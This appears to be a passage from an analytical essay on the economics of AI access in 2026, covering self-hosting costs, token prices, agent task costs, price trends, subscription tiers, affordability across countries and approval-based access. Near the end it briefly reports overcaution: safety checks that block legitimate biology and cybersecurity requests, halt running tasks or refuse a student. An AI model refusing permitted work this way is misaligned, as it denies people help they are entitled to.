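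The assumption that hardware runs at full speed matters most for small firms. Pan and colleagues recommend the $2,000 card to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and say they will break even within three months. But they assume the card produces around 100 million tokens a month. A firm that replaced 10 million GPT-5 tokens a month would save about $70 a month, so it would need more than two years to break even.

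### A household's bill

Suppose a household uses 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens a month. That is enough for 500 answers of 400 tokens each, with each answer based on several pages of text. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a middling list price for a capable model, the bill is $6 + $3 = $9 a month.

The four Mac Studios that ran a compressed K3 cost about $64,000. Spread over four years, that is about $1,333 a month before electricity, or nearly 150 times as much. If the household resold the Macs for half the price, they would still cost about $667 a month.

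Low utilisation accounts for most of the difference. At the speeds MindStudio reports, the Macs would need about six hours for the household's monthly work, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time. If 119 households took turns and kept the Macs busy day and night, each would pay about $11 a month, which is close to the hosted price but still above it, and some would have to wait until the middle of the night. The Macs would no longer be idle, but they would still read the weights for only one household at a time.

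Sharing costs less than owning even a cheaper machine. A $2,000 graphics card costs about $42 a month over four years, and the models that fit on it are weaker than the shared ones available for $9.

### Who does save by owning

Owning a machine can make sense for an organisation with enough steady work to fill its own batches. Automated agents can help fill them overnight by testing software or sorting through documents. A company that would otherwise pay frontier prices doesn't need to keep the machine very busy, as the GLM-5.2 result shows.

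People who run small models in bulk can save money by buying much cheaper hardware. Knoop and Holtmann tested models with 8 to 27 billion weights on consumer graphics cards. They calculate that a $2,000 card would pay for itself in 292 days if it replaced 30 million tokens a day from GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. With a small model and short requests, that workload uses only a few per cent of the card's capacity. But at a million tokens a day, the card would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself, and the household above would need more than 300 years. Long documents slow the card and lengthen the payback further.

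Reports of much larger savings often compare a small model with a big one. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion weights to follow fixed procedures, and reports that running it on a rented A100, an older data-centre chip, costs about 65 times less per token than using Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its API. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) instead compares an A100 with cheap APIs that charge 15 to 60 cents per million tokens. Renting the chip for a month costs $2,241, so it would have to process between 3.7 and 14.9 billion tokens in that time to break even, which is more than it can handle. Someone whose task suits a small model can therefore get much of the saving from a cheap hosted model.

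People who already own a suitable computer don't need to count its purchase price. Kang, in *The Open-Model Cost Chart Everyone's Sharing Is API Prices*, reports about 75 tokens a second from a 27-billion-weight model on an RTX 3090, a graphics card that sells for about $800 second-hand. At roughly that speed, the household's monthly work would take little more than an hour and use less than ten cents of electricity. Someone who bought the card for games would save almost all of the $9 if the weaker model were good enough. Kang doesn't recommend buying a card to save money, since a cheap API to a much larger model offers more ability per dollar.

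### Depending on the owner

Expensive hardware doesn't by itself exclude anyone from using a model, as long as the hardware's owner is willing to share the machine. But people who share a machine depend on whoever runs it, so Premise 2 has to rest on the terms that owners set rather than on the price of the machines.

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had given subscribers a monthly allowance of requests, with requests to better models counting several times. In June 2026, according to *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), a request to Claude Opus went from counting three times to 27 times for people who stayed on that system, so the same allowance covered a ninth as many. That is a large change, although the article's author works on a tool for running models locally and has an interest in making hosted AI look unreliable.

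This dependence matters less when users can switch providers. Batching favours large hosts, but smaller ones can also do it efficiently. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope estimated that an efficient batch of about 2,000 conversations produces some 128,000 tokens a second, around a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for its Gemini models. That is still a lot of customers for a newcomer, but it leaves room for many competing hosts. If one of them raises its price for K3, a customer can move to another and keep the same model. Someone who relies on Claude Opus can choose only between Anthropic and the partners Anthropic selects.

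## What hosted models charge, per token and per task

Someone who can't afford a server may not be able to afford a hosted model either. Checking this requires separating four amounts that people loosely call the price of AI.

The provider's cost is what the hosting company spends on chips, electricity and staff to produce an answer. The list price is the rate it publishes, usually per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. The effective price is a customer's total bill after discounts, divided by the number of tokens. The cost of a task is what the customer pays to complete a piece of work, which depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. Customers' bills can rise even when a company halves its list price, if its new model uses three times as many tokens.

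### List prices

These were the list prices going into December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and the host has kept ready for reuse.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
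| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), from 1 December | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

The rates for Fable come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and those for Opus come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The rates for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI, and those for K3 come from Kimi, Moonshot AI's developer service. *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026) lists the prices of Luna and of the Google and Meta models. DeepSeek's prices come from Yotta Labs (2026), which hosts open-weight models.

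The most expensive models in the table cost 80 times as much per token as the cheapest. The household whose monthly use cost $9 in the earlier example would pay the same for K3, $24 for Astra and 30 cents for Luna.

Customers who never switch models can pay too much. In October, Moonshot replaced K3 with a new flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that costs a third less, but it didn't cut K3's price, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). Ramp, a corporate spending platform that tracks what its customers pay for AI, found a more extreme case in April 2026. Businesses were paying an average of $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and $1.42 for the much more capable GPT-5.5. Part of that gap may come from differences in the work they gave the two models.

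### What one agent task costs

A chatbot usually answers a question in one response. An agent, such as a coding assistant, works in steps. It reads a file, makes a change, runs a test and reads the result. At each step the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, because the model stores nothing between requests.

If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 10,000 tokens to the conversation, its requests grow from 10,000 tokens to 200,000 and total 2.1 million. Only 200,000 of those are new. The model has already processed the other 1.9 million, so the host can reuse the stored results and charge much less for those tokens.

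Rounded slightly, the task uses 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and perhaps 50,000 output tokens. On GPT-6.2 Astra it costs:

- 1.8 million cached tokens × $0.40 per million = $0.72
- 200,000 new tokens × $8 per million = $1.60
- 50,000 output tokens × $40 per million = $2.00

The total is $4.32. Without caching, the input alone would cost $16 and the total would be $18. The same sum for other models gives these figures:

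| Model | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.32 | $18.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3.96 | $18.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $1.89 | $6.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.08 | $4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.07 | $0.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.06 | $0.23 |

Caching explains much of the gap between effective prices and list prices. The Astra task cost an average of $2.11 per million tokens, although new input costs $8 and output $40. In Ramp's April figures, businesses paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output.

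Storing the text can cost extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to keep text for five minutes, and twice the normal price to keep it for an hour. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep Astra's text for 30 minutes. If that rate replaces the ordinary $8 input price, as Anthropic's storage rates do, the Astra task costs $4.72. Kimi charges nothing extra for five-minute storage, so the K3 task still costs $1.89. Storing the text for an hour raises that to $2.49.

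These time limits matter most when a person is involved. Suppose a programmer using Fable takes a ten-minute break when the conversation is 200,000 tokens long. If the programmer had returned within five minutes, reusing the stored text would have cost 4 cents. After ten minutes, the model has to process all of it again, which costs $2.

Long inputs can also cost extra, particularly on the cheapest models. Willison notes that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Luna and Ember for requests of up to 100,000 tokens, but five times as much above that. Half the requests in the 20-step task would exceed 100,000 tokens, raising Haiku's cost from about 6 cents to 21. Luna's higher rate starts above 272,000 tokens and Ember's above 200,000, so neither would apply to this task. K3 has no surcharge for long inputs.

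Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic takes half off large jobs that don't need an immediate answer, and Kimi's *Model Pricing* lists a 40% discount. In September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed peak hours that match the Chinese working day, with prices halved at all other times, so an American office worker would pay the lower rate all day. Anthropic also charges more for speed, doubling the price for a version of Fable that runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

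Most people in rich countries can afford to use the best models for an occasional hard task, which costs about $4. Using them all day costs enough to be a business expense. A professional who ran 20 of these tasks every working day would spend about $1,900 a month on Astra, $475 on Sol or $28 on Luna.

### Why the list price is a poor guide to the bill

The comparison above assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, and in practice they differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it costs to run its whole set of tests on each model. Willison reproduced these figures in October:

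| Model | List price, input / output | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 | $2,407 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | $3,658 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $5,324 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $7,260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $13,129 |

GPT-6 Astra cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5 but 27% less for the full set of tests. Fable 5.1 had the same list price as Astra and cost two and a half times as much to run, but Argon, Astra and Fable 5.1 all scored 53 on the firm's index. Argon's price doubled on 1 December, but it should still cost slightly less than Astra did. The firm ran these models at their highest settings, which most people wouldn't choose for everyday work.

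Those settings control how long a model reasons before it answers. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 12 cents at the "high" setting and 89 cents at "max". Haiku 5.5, one of the cheapest models, cost about 4 cents per test task at a low setting and 25 cents at a much higher one, and its score on the index rose from about 19 to 34.5. Muse Ember, which has the same basic list price, scored 36 at 14 cents per task.

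Failed attempts cost money too. In imec's test, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 8 cents per solved task and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $2.45, but Opus solved about 50% more tasks. DeepSeek's model is much cheaper if a computer can check the answers. If a person has to check every attempt, it is cheaper only while checking costs less than about $3 per attempt, or six minutes of work at $30 an hour. Above that, Opus is cheaper because the person checks fewer failures for each success. People with well-paid jobs therefore have more reason to buy the best model than token prices suggest.

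### How fast prices fall

In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a widely cited estimate of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance was falling. Its researchers took a score that one model had reached on a test and found the cheapest model at each later date that scored at least as high. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. In March 2023 GPT-4 answered 33% of those questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens, for a mix of input and output. By December 2024 a model called Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost 12 cents per million tokens.

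Across six tests, the price per token of models that reach a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest declines came in the last year of data, which ended in February 2025, and Epoch was unsure whether they would continue. Because the comparison uses prices per token, it overstates how much cheaper a task became with newer models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

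Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with that problem by working out the cost of a complete test, reasoning included. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The value of c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. They rescaled the scores so that a gain near 100% counts for more than the same gain in the middle. Among the models that offered the best value at each date, cost fell 5- to 10-fold per year. They attribute about a 3-fold yearly decline to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

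The rates behind that average vary widely. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold per year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The estimate for programming is uncertain because it relies on 21 prices for 19 models.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked the prices of models in three price brackets, regardless of what the models could do. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest bracket (a fall of 47% per year) and every 1.55 years in the middle bracket (36% per year). The most expensive bracket had no clear trend. The fits are loose, since time explains only 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation in prices, from the cheapest bracket to the most expensive. Sorting models by price also hides some of the decline, because a top model that gets much cheaper drops out of the top bracket.

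Du's rates are much slower than the other two, but they don't contradict them. AI companies keep replacing their models with better ones at similar prices, so the price of a fixed level of ability falls much faster than the price of the best model. If the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found continued, in a year a model as good as today's Astra would do the $4.32 task for 43 to 86 cents. Someone who always uses the newest model can expect to save much less.

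### Why bills can still rise

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold per year, as those models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

Longer tasks are another reason. If the agent takes 40 steps instead of 20, the later requests are much longer, so total input rises from 2.1 million tokens to 8.2 million. On Astra, doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by about 2.4 with caching and 3.7 without.

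A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it does more reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, but the cost of Willison's pelican test rose from 63 cents to 89 cents at the "max" setting. At "high" it fell from 18 cents to 12 cents, so whether the upgrade would lower a customer's bill depends on the setting they use.

The top of the range also became more expensive in 2026. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 5, and twice as much for Fable 5. Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison, wrote in August that people used to wait for a better model at the same price or less, but Fable's cost made them think about which work needed it.

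People use more tokens when tokens get cheaper. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that the trading firm Citadel Securities found total spending on AI rising as the cost per token fell. Most of that extra spending is presumably voluntary, and someone with the same needs as last year can pay less, unless they have to keep up with a rival.

### The price war of 2026

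In spring 2026 some technology companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, insisted that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how this enthusiasm had faded by summer. Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal rankings of token use in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code. Customers who pay by the token are charged for every extra step an agent takes, and businesses began to make cheaper models the default for their staff.

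Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses pay fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September. Part of the fall came from price cuts; OpenAI, for example, had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. The rest came from customers moving to cheaper models. Roytburg reports that frontier models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said companies were turning to middle-tier models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. At Ramp's April rates, a company that moved all its work from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 would have cut its average price by 38% without any change in list prices.

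The 41% therefore overstates how much cheaper the same product became. Growth in agent work could also have lowered the average price, because agents mostly send cheaper cached text, even though each of their jobs costs more than a chat. Ramp's separate list of prices by model gives an average of 72 cents for April, which is hard to reconcile with $1.15 in March unless the two series use different methods. It is more certain that the average fell than how much it fell.

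The evidence that the heaviest users were cutting back is weaker. Ramp's top 1% of businesses spent about $7,200 per employee in August, almost 10% less than in July. But many engineers take holidays in August, and Ramp had already raised its July figure from $7,400 to $8,000 because of late transactions. A similar revision to the August figure would remove most of the fall.

The bigger cuts to list prices came after Ramp's September report:

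| Date | New model | Price of the model it replaced | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

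A 90% price cut brought Haiku level with Luna, and Meta launched Muse Ember at the same basic rate in November. The saving can be larger than the list price shows. Anthropic told Mills that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5, although its list price is only 20% lower.

Some prices went up. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 and $10, with prices scheduled to double on 1 December. DeepSeek once charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V4 Flash, but by September it was charging $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak and twice that at peak times. Its replacement, V4.1 Flash, is cheaper, but its off-peak output price is still more than double the original $0.28.

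### Whether the low prices will last

Prices this low might depend on investors willing to lose money. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, claims that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders are funding the gap. Outsiders can't easily check this for Luna or Haiku, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep those models' sizes secret.

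K3's price is easier to check. In vLLM's test, the hardware cost 77 cents an hour per coding session. If 98% of the input is cached, a typical request in that test costs about 5.7 cents at Moonshot's list price. A session that sends one request a minute would bring in about $3.40 an hour, more than four times the hardware cost, so the machine would cover its cost even if it were in use only a quarter of the time. K3's price therefore seems to leave a comfortable margin for an efficient host, although this calculation leaves out staff and the cost of training the model.

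Training costs are harder to recover than inference costs. Inference margins exclude training, so a company can make money on every answer and still lose money overall. If investors lost patience, the companies might raise prices or train fewer new models. But anyone can already download K3, and hosts could keep selling access to it for roughly what it costs to run. That limits how much a company can charge for a closed model of similar quality.

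Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-weight or Chinese models, according to Roytburg. These models can still put pressure on prices, because providers risk losing customers who could switch to them. Developers switch more readily. Mills reports that use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter rose 172% in one week in September, making it the most-used model there.

The market has also become less concentrated. Du calculates a standard concentration index, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and falls as the market divides among more firms. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five.

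Memory is scarce, and shortages could push prices back up. The increases at Google and DeepSeek show that some companies charge more even during a price war. Some current prices are also temporary offers. In March 2027, OpenAI will raise its surcharge for the fastest version of Astra from three times the standard rate to six.

The best models are the most likely to rise in price because they have the fewest substitutes. Anthropic's effective price was nearly double OpenAI's throughout the year up to September. Kharazian took this as a sign that Anthropic had some pricing power, though he thought it was weakening. Cheap models face more competition, and customers would switch to a rival or an open-weight model if prices rose sharply. Someone who needs the newest Fable is therefore more likely to see a return to the prices of early 2026 than someone who can manage with Luna.

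## What free users, subscribers and approved customers can use

Ordinary people who use AI mostly do so through a free app or a monthly subscription, rather than paying by the token. The company that runs the app decides which model they get and how much they can use it. So the truth of premise 2 of the exclusion argument, that people who can't buy the hardware can't use the model on useful terms, depends mostly on what these plans include.

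### What the plans include

The table shows which models people could use in early December 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's plan comparison, Google's *Get more out of Gemini* and, for Meta's personal agent, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

| Service | Free | About $20 a month | $100 to $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
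| ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol for chat, GPT-6 Astra for longer work | GPT-6 Astra for both |
| Claude | Sonnet and Haiku | Opus too, and Fable for an extra charge | Fable too |
| Gemini | Google picks the model | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Muse | Agent with a weekly limit | Higher limit | Highest limit ($100) |

Until August 2026, OpenAI limited how many messages free ChatGPT users could send. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that they would get unlimited text chats with Luna, the cheapest model of its generation. Limits remain on file uploads, images and other tools.

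The same announcement gives a rough idea of what free users miss. On a set of financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, an older model. Sol, which subscribers got, gave 68% fewer. On questions like these, a free user gained far more from the new model than they would have by also paying. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and subscribers have since moved on to GPT-6. The gap between the free and paid models is probably wider on long tasks, where errors build up.

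ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan, Plus, includes Astra only in Work and Codex, the parts of the service for longer jobs and programming. OpenAI estimates that subscribers can send Astra 5 to 45 messages every five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 for GPT-6 Luna, and a weekly limit may also apply. One message can start a long piece of work. If five messages each started a job like the 20-step agent task, which costs $4.32 at Astra's list price, the work would cost $21.60 at that price, more than a month's subscription.

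The $100 plan adds Astra to ordinary chat and removes the five-hour limit on Work and Codex. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, new subscribers to the $200 plan get a smaller allowance than earlier subscribers did for the same price. OpenAI attributes the change to more efficient models, so subscribers may be able to do as much as before, but they can't easily check.

Claude's free plan doesn't include Opus, Fable or Claude Code. The $20 Pro plan adds Opus and Claude Code, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says Pro subscribers must pay for Fable by use. Subscribers to the two higher plans, which cost $100 and $200 according to AI Toolbox, can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

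Gizmodo's *How Much Does It (Really) Cost to Use Claude Fable* reported in June that Pro subscribers could use the new Fable model within their normal allowance for about two weeks. In July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, Anthropic gave them a one-time $100 credit and moved them to pay-per-use pricing. At Fable 5.2's current price, $100 would cover about 25 of the 20-step tasks, and five tasks cost about as much as a month of Pro.

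The companies blame a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic said in June that it would put Fable back into its plans when capacity allowed, and Notebookcheck (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson gave capacity as a reason for the limits on Astra. Shortages often affect free users first. Google warns that when capacity changes, it may restrict people without a Pro or Ultra plan before those who have one.

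Heavy users don't always get more use per dollar. Claude's $200 plan allows ten times as much weekly use as its $20 plan, for ten times the price. Google's $200 plan allows 20 times as much use as its $20 plan and 80 times as much as its free plan.

### Agents reach the $20 plan

OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working for a person between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. This could help people who don't have a secretary, and the savings from one cheaper contract might pay for the subscription.

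At first, only subscribers paying at least $100 a month could use Dots. On 2 December 2026, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers and to people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a month earlier the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had called Dots "compute-heavy" and said wider access would need a breakthrough in efficiency.

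OpenAI says it has made that breakthrough. Part of the saving comes from a change in November, when Dots began sending some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. On the harder tasks in OpenAI's own test of everyday errands, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra. A $20 subscriber therefore gets the same assistant that $100 subscribers had in September, but it often runs on a smaller model, which probably doesn't matter for ordering groceries.

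Meta went further and made its agent free. When Muse launched in the United States in September, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the vast majority of people should manage within the free tier. Social Media Today puts the free allowance at 100 million tokens a week, enough for almost 50 of the 20-step tasks. At the list price of Muse Ember, Meta's cheapest model, the computing for that many tasks would be worth about $2.50 a week. Muse may run on a more expensive model, but few people will get near the limit.

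Muse also suggests tasks it could do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presents this as a way to help the many people who don't know what to do with AI.

Other agent features are still limited to paying users or certain countries. Claude's free users can't schedule tasks or hand them off. Google's tool for completing tasks in the Chrome browser starts at $4.99 a month and is available only in the United States and India.

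### Who pays for free use

Axios counted about 50 million ChatGPT subscribers in July, or about one in 18 of its weekly users. In August, OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 1 billion.

If each of the 50 million subscribers paid $20, OpenAI would collect $1 billion a month, or about $1 for every user. The true average is uncertain because some people pay $8 and others $200. The household in the earlier examples gets 500 answers a month, which would cost 30 cents at GPT-6 Luna's list price. Even if all 1 billion users asked that much, the bill would be $300 million a month. Subscribers could therefore cover plain text chat for everyone, although images, voice and file analysis would add to the cost.

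Advertising brings in some money too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that free users in certain countries may see ads, and its *What is ChatGPT Go?* says the company is also testing them on Go, its $8 plan. In *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, Jonathan Donner of the research organisation Caribou says advertising may work best for people who have enough money to interest advertisers but not enough to subscribe. Someone with very little to spend is worth less to an advertiser and costs just as much to serve.

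Muse has no ads, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that the agent doesn't share conversations with the company's advertising systems. Wang says that subscriptions help cover computing costs and that Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. In the meantime, Meta can pay for Muse out of its large advertising business.

Investors pay for much of the rest. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and another that it is struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its target valuation. Based on the figures above, free text chat can account for only a small part of the cash burn. Training and new data centres are more likely causes. If money ran short, OpenAI would save more by training less or cutting back its agents than by cutting off free chat users.

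### What $20 means in different countries

A $20 plan costs an American about as much as two cheap lunches. The table compares the US prices of three plans with round figures for national income per person, before tax.

| Country | Income per month | $5 plan | $20 plan | $100 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Brazil | $800 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 13% |
| India | $230 | 2% | 9% | 43% |
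| Uganda | $80 | 6% | 25% | 125% |

A $20 plan takes up the same share of the average income in Uganda as a $1,750 plan would in the United States. Most people earn less than the average, because high earners pull it up and because it is based on national income, which includes company profits that are not paid out as wages.

Some companies charge less in poorer countries. Anthropic says that the price of Claude Pro varies by region, but it has no standing discounts for individuals. OpenAI adjusts the price of its Go plan in some markets. It launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and began offering new sign-ups a free year that November. Google offered Indian customers of the phone company Reliance Jio 18 free months of its Pro plan if they kept a qualifying 5G plan.

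OpenAI's Go plan is a worse deal than it was at its worldwide launch, when it offered ten times as many messages as the free version. Free users now have unlimited text chats with the same model, so Go subscribers mainly get more images, uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory. A cheap regional plan doesn't give people much more access to frontier AI if it runs on the free model.

Google's cheapest paid plan costs $4.99 in the United States and doubles the free allowance. In September, Google was offering college students a free year of its $20 plan. Meta launched its first paid chatbot plans in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* lists the same prices, $7.99 and $19.99, for all three countries, although people in Singapore are many times richer than people in the other two.

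Subscriptions can also be awkward to pay for. OpenAI bills in dollars outside a limited set of countries, and Donner doubts that many more people can pay by monthly subscription and credit card. He compares AI with prepaid mobile data, which people in poorer countries ration, and asks whether AI companies will sell access in similarly small amounts.

People need a phone and a connection to use even a free chatbot. A 300-word answer takes up about 2 kilobytes, so 500 answers use roughly a megabyte, plus whatever else the app sends. Text chat therefore adds little to a data bill, though voice and images add much more. The phone is a bigger obstacle. A $60 smartphone that lasts three years costs $1.67 a month, or 2% of the average Ugandan income, but the buyer usually has to pay most of a month's income upfront.

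### When money isn't the barrier

In November 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy access to it. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and even a modest research group might be approved.

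Governments can withhold permission too. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the law and national security site Lawfare, describes the American system. An executive order in June set out a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine the strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable, from 12 June to 1 July. Subscribers who had expected to use Fable within their normal allowance until 23 June lost most of that time.

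OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Axios, only trusted partners and selected organisations could use GPT-5.6 Sol before the wider release. Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice.

Access also depends on where people live. In April, Google's list of countries where it sold its AI plans left out China, Russia, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In Namibia it sold the $20 plan but not the cheaper one. The free version may still be available where paid plans are not, and people in China have strong domestic models. Ethiopians and Congolese have fewer local alternatives, although they may be able to use open-weight models through another host.

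The safety case for requiring approval is strongest where one misuse could do great harm. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, but if defenders get it first, they can fix some flaws before attackers find them. In biology, knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and closing that person's account afterwards wouldn't undo the damage. Charging for access does little to prevent either kind of misuse, since a criminal group can afford $200 a month.

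Safeguards hinder some honest users. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on biology and cybersecurity requests sometimes affect legitimate ones, and Notebookcheck describes a check on Astra that can stop a task while it is running. Gizmodo reported complaints that Fable 5's safeguards made it unusable for some purposes. A model may refuse requests from a microbiology student that it would answer for an approved laboratory.

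The other complaint is that approval gives insiders an economic advantage. Axios describes a hierarchy that runs from free users up to an insider class testing abilities that everyone else can only read about. How much this matters depends on the kind of restriction. Mythos and Fable differ mainly in two fields, so a shopkeeper or an accountant loses very little without Mythos. But a small security company that Anthropic turns down could lose customers to an approved competitor, even if the rule is sensible.

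A staged release such as GPT-5.6's restricts access only temporarily, but it does so for every kind of work. A software company or trading firm with early access could use it to get ahead of its rivals, and the safety case for staging the release is not a reason for those particular firms to go first. A head start of a few weeks may be worth little when competing models are nearly as good. The objection would be stronger if previews were longer, particularly if the same companies were chosen every time.

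### A free user who runs out

A tenant who asks the free version of Claude about a 40-page lease during a dispute with a landlord may soon reach the usage limit. Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage* says only that the limit resets every five hours and varies with demand. Engadget's *Claude AI* estimated in June that most people could send 15 to 40 messages in that time, but long documents and complicated questions use up the limit faster, and some people reach it after a few prompts.

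Running out of a usage allowance is a nuisance for someone with a week to spare, but it could make the access nearly worthless for someone with a hearing the next morning.

The lease is about 27,000 tokens long, so another question about it would cost less than 6 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price, even if the model processed the whole lease again. But free users can't buy a few extra questions, because Anthropic sells usage credits only to people with a paid plan. The tenant has to wait, pay $20 for a month's subscription or set up a developer account. Selling AI in the small amounts that Donner describes would solve this problem without making anything free.

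ChatGPT would probably let the tenant continue, because its text chats are now unlimited, but each conversation can hold only so much text. In June, before the switch to Luna, OpenAI gave free users room for about 12 pages at a time, and a conversation can still fill up after a few long exchanges. The user can then start a new one with a summary of the old, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction. It could also leave out the disputed clause of the lease. The tenant could paste in one section at a time, or switch to Gemini when Claude runs out, and would probably get through the lease with some patience.

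Kevin Frazier imagines a shop owner whose free chatbot times out after five exchanges. This is therefore a fair description of free Claude on a bad day, but not of ChatGPT since August. Both the tenant and the shop owner would be worse off if they needed an agent to work for hours rather than a chatbot to answer questions. They could use Muse if it were available in their country, but otherwise they would probably need a subscription.

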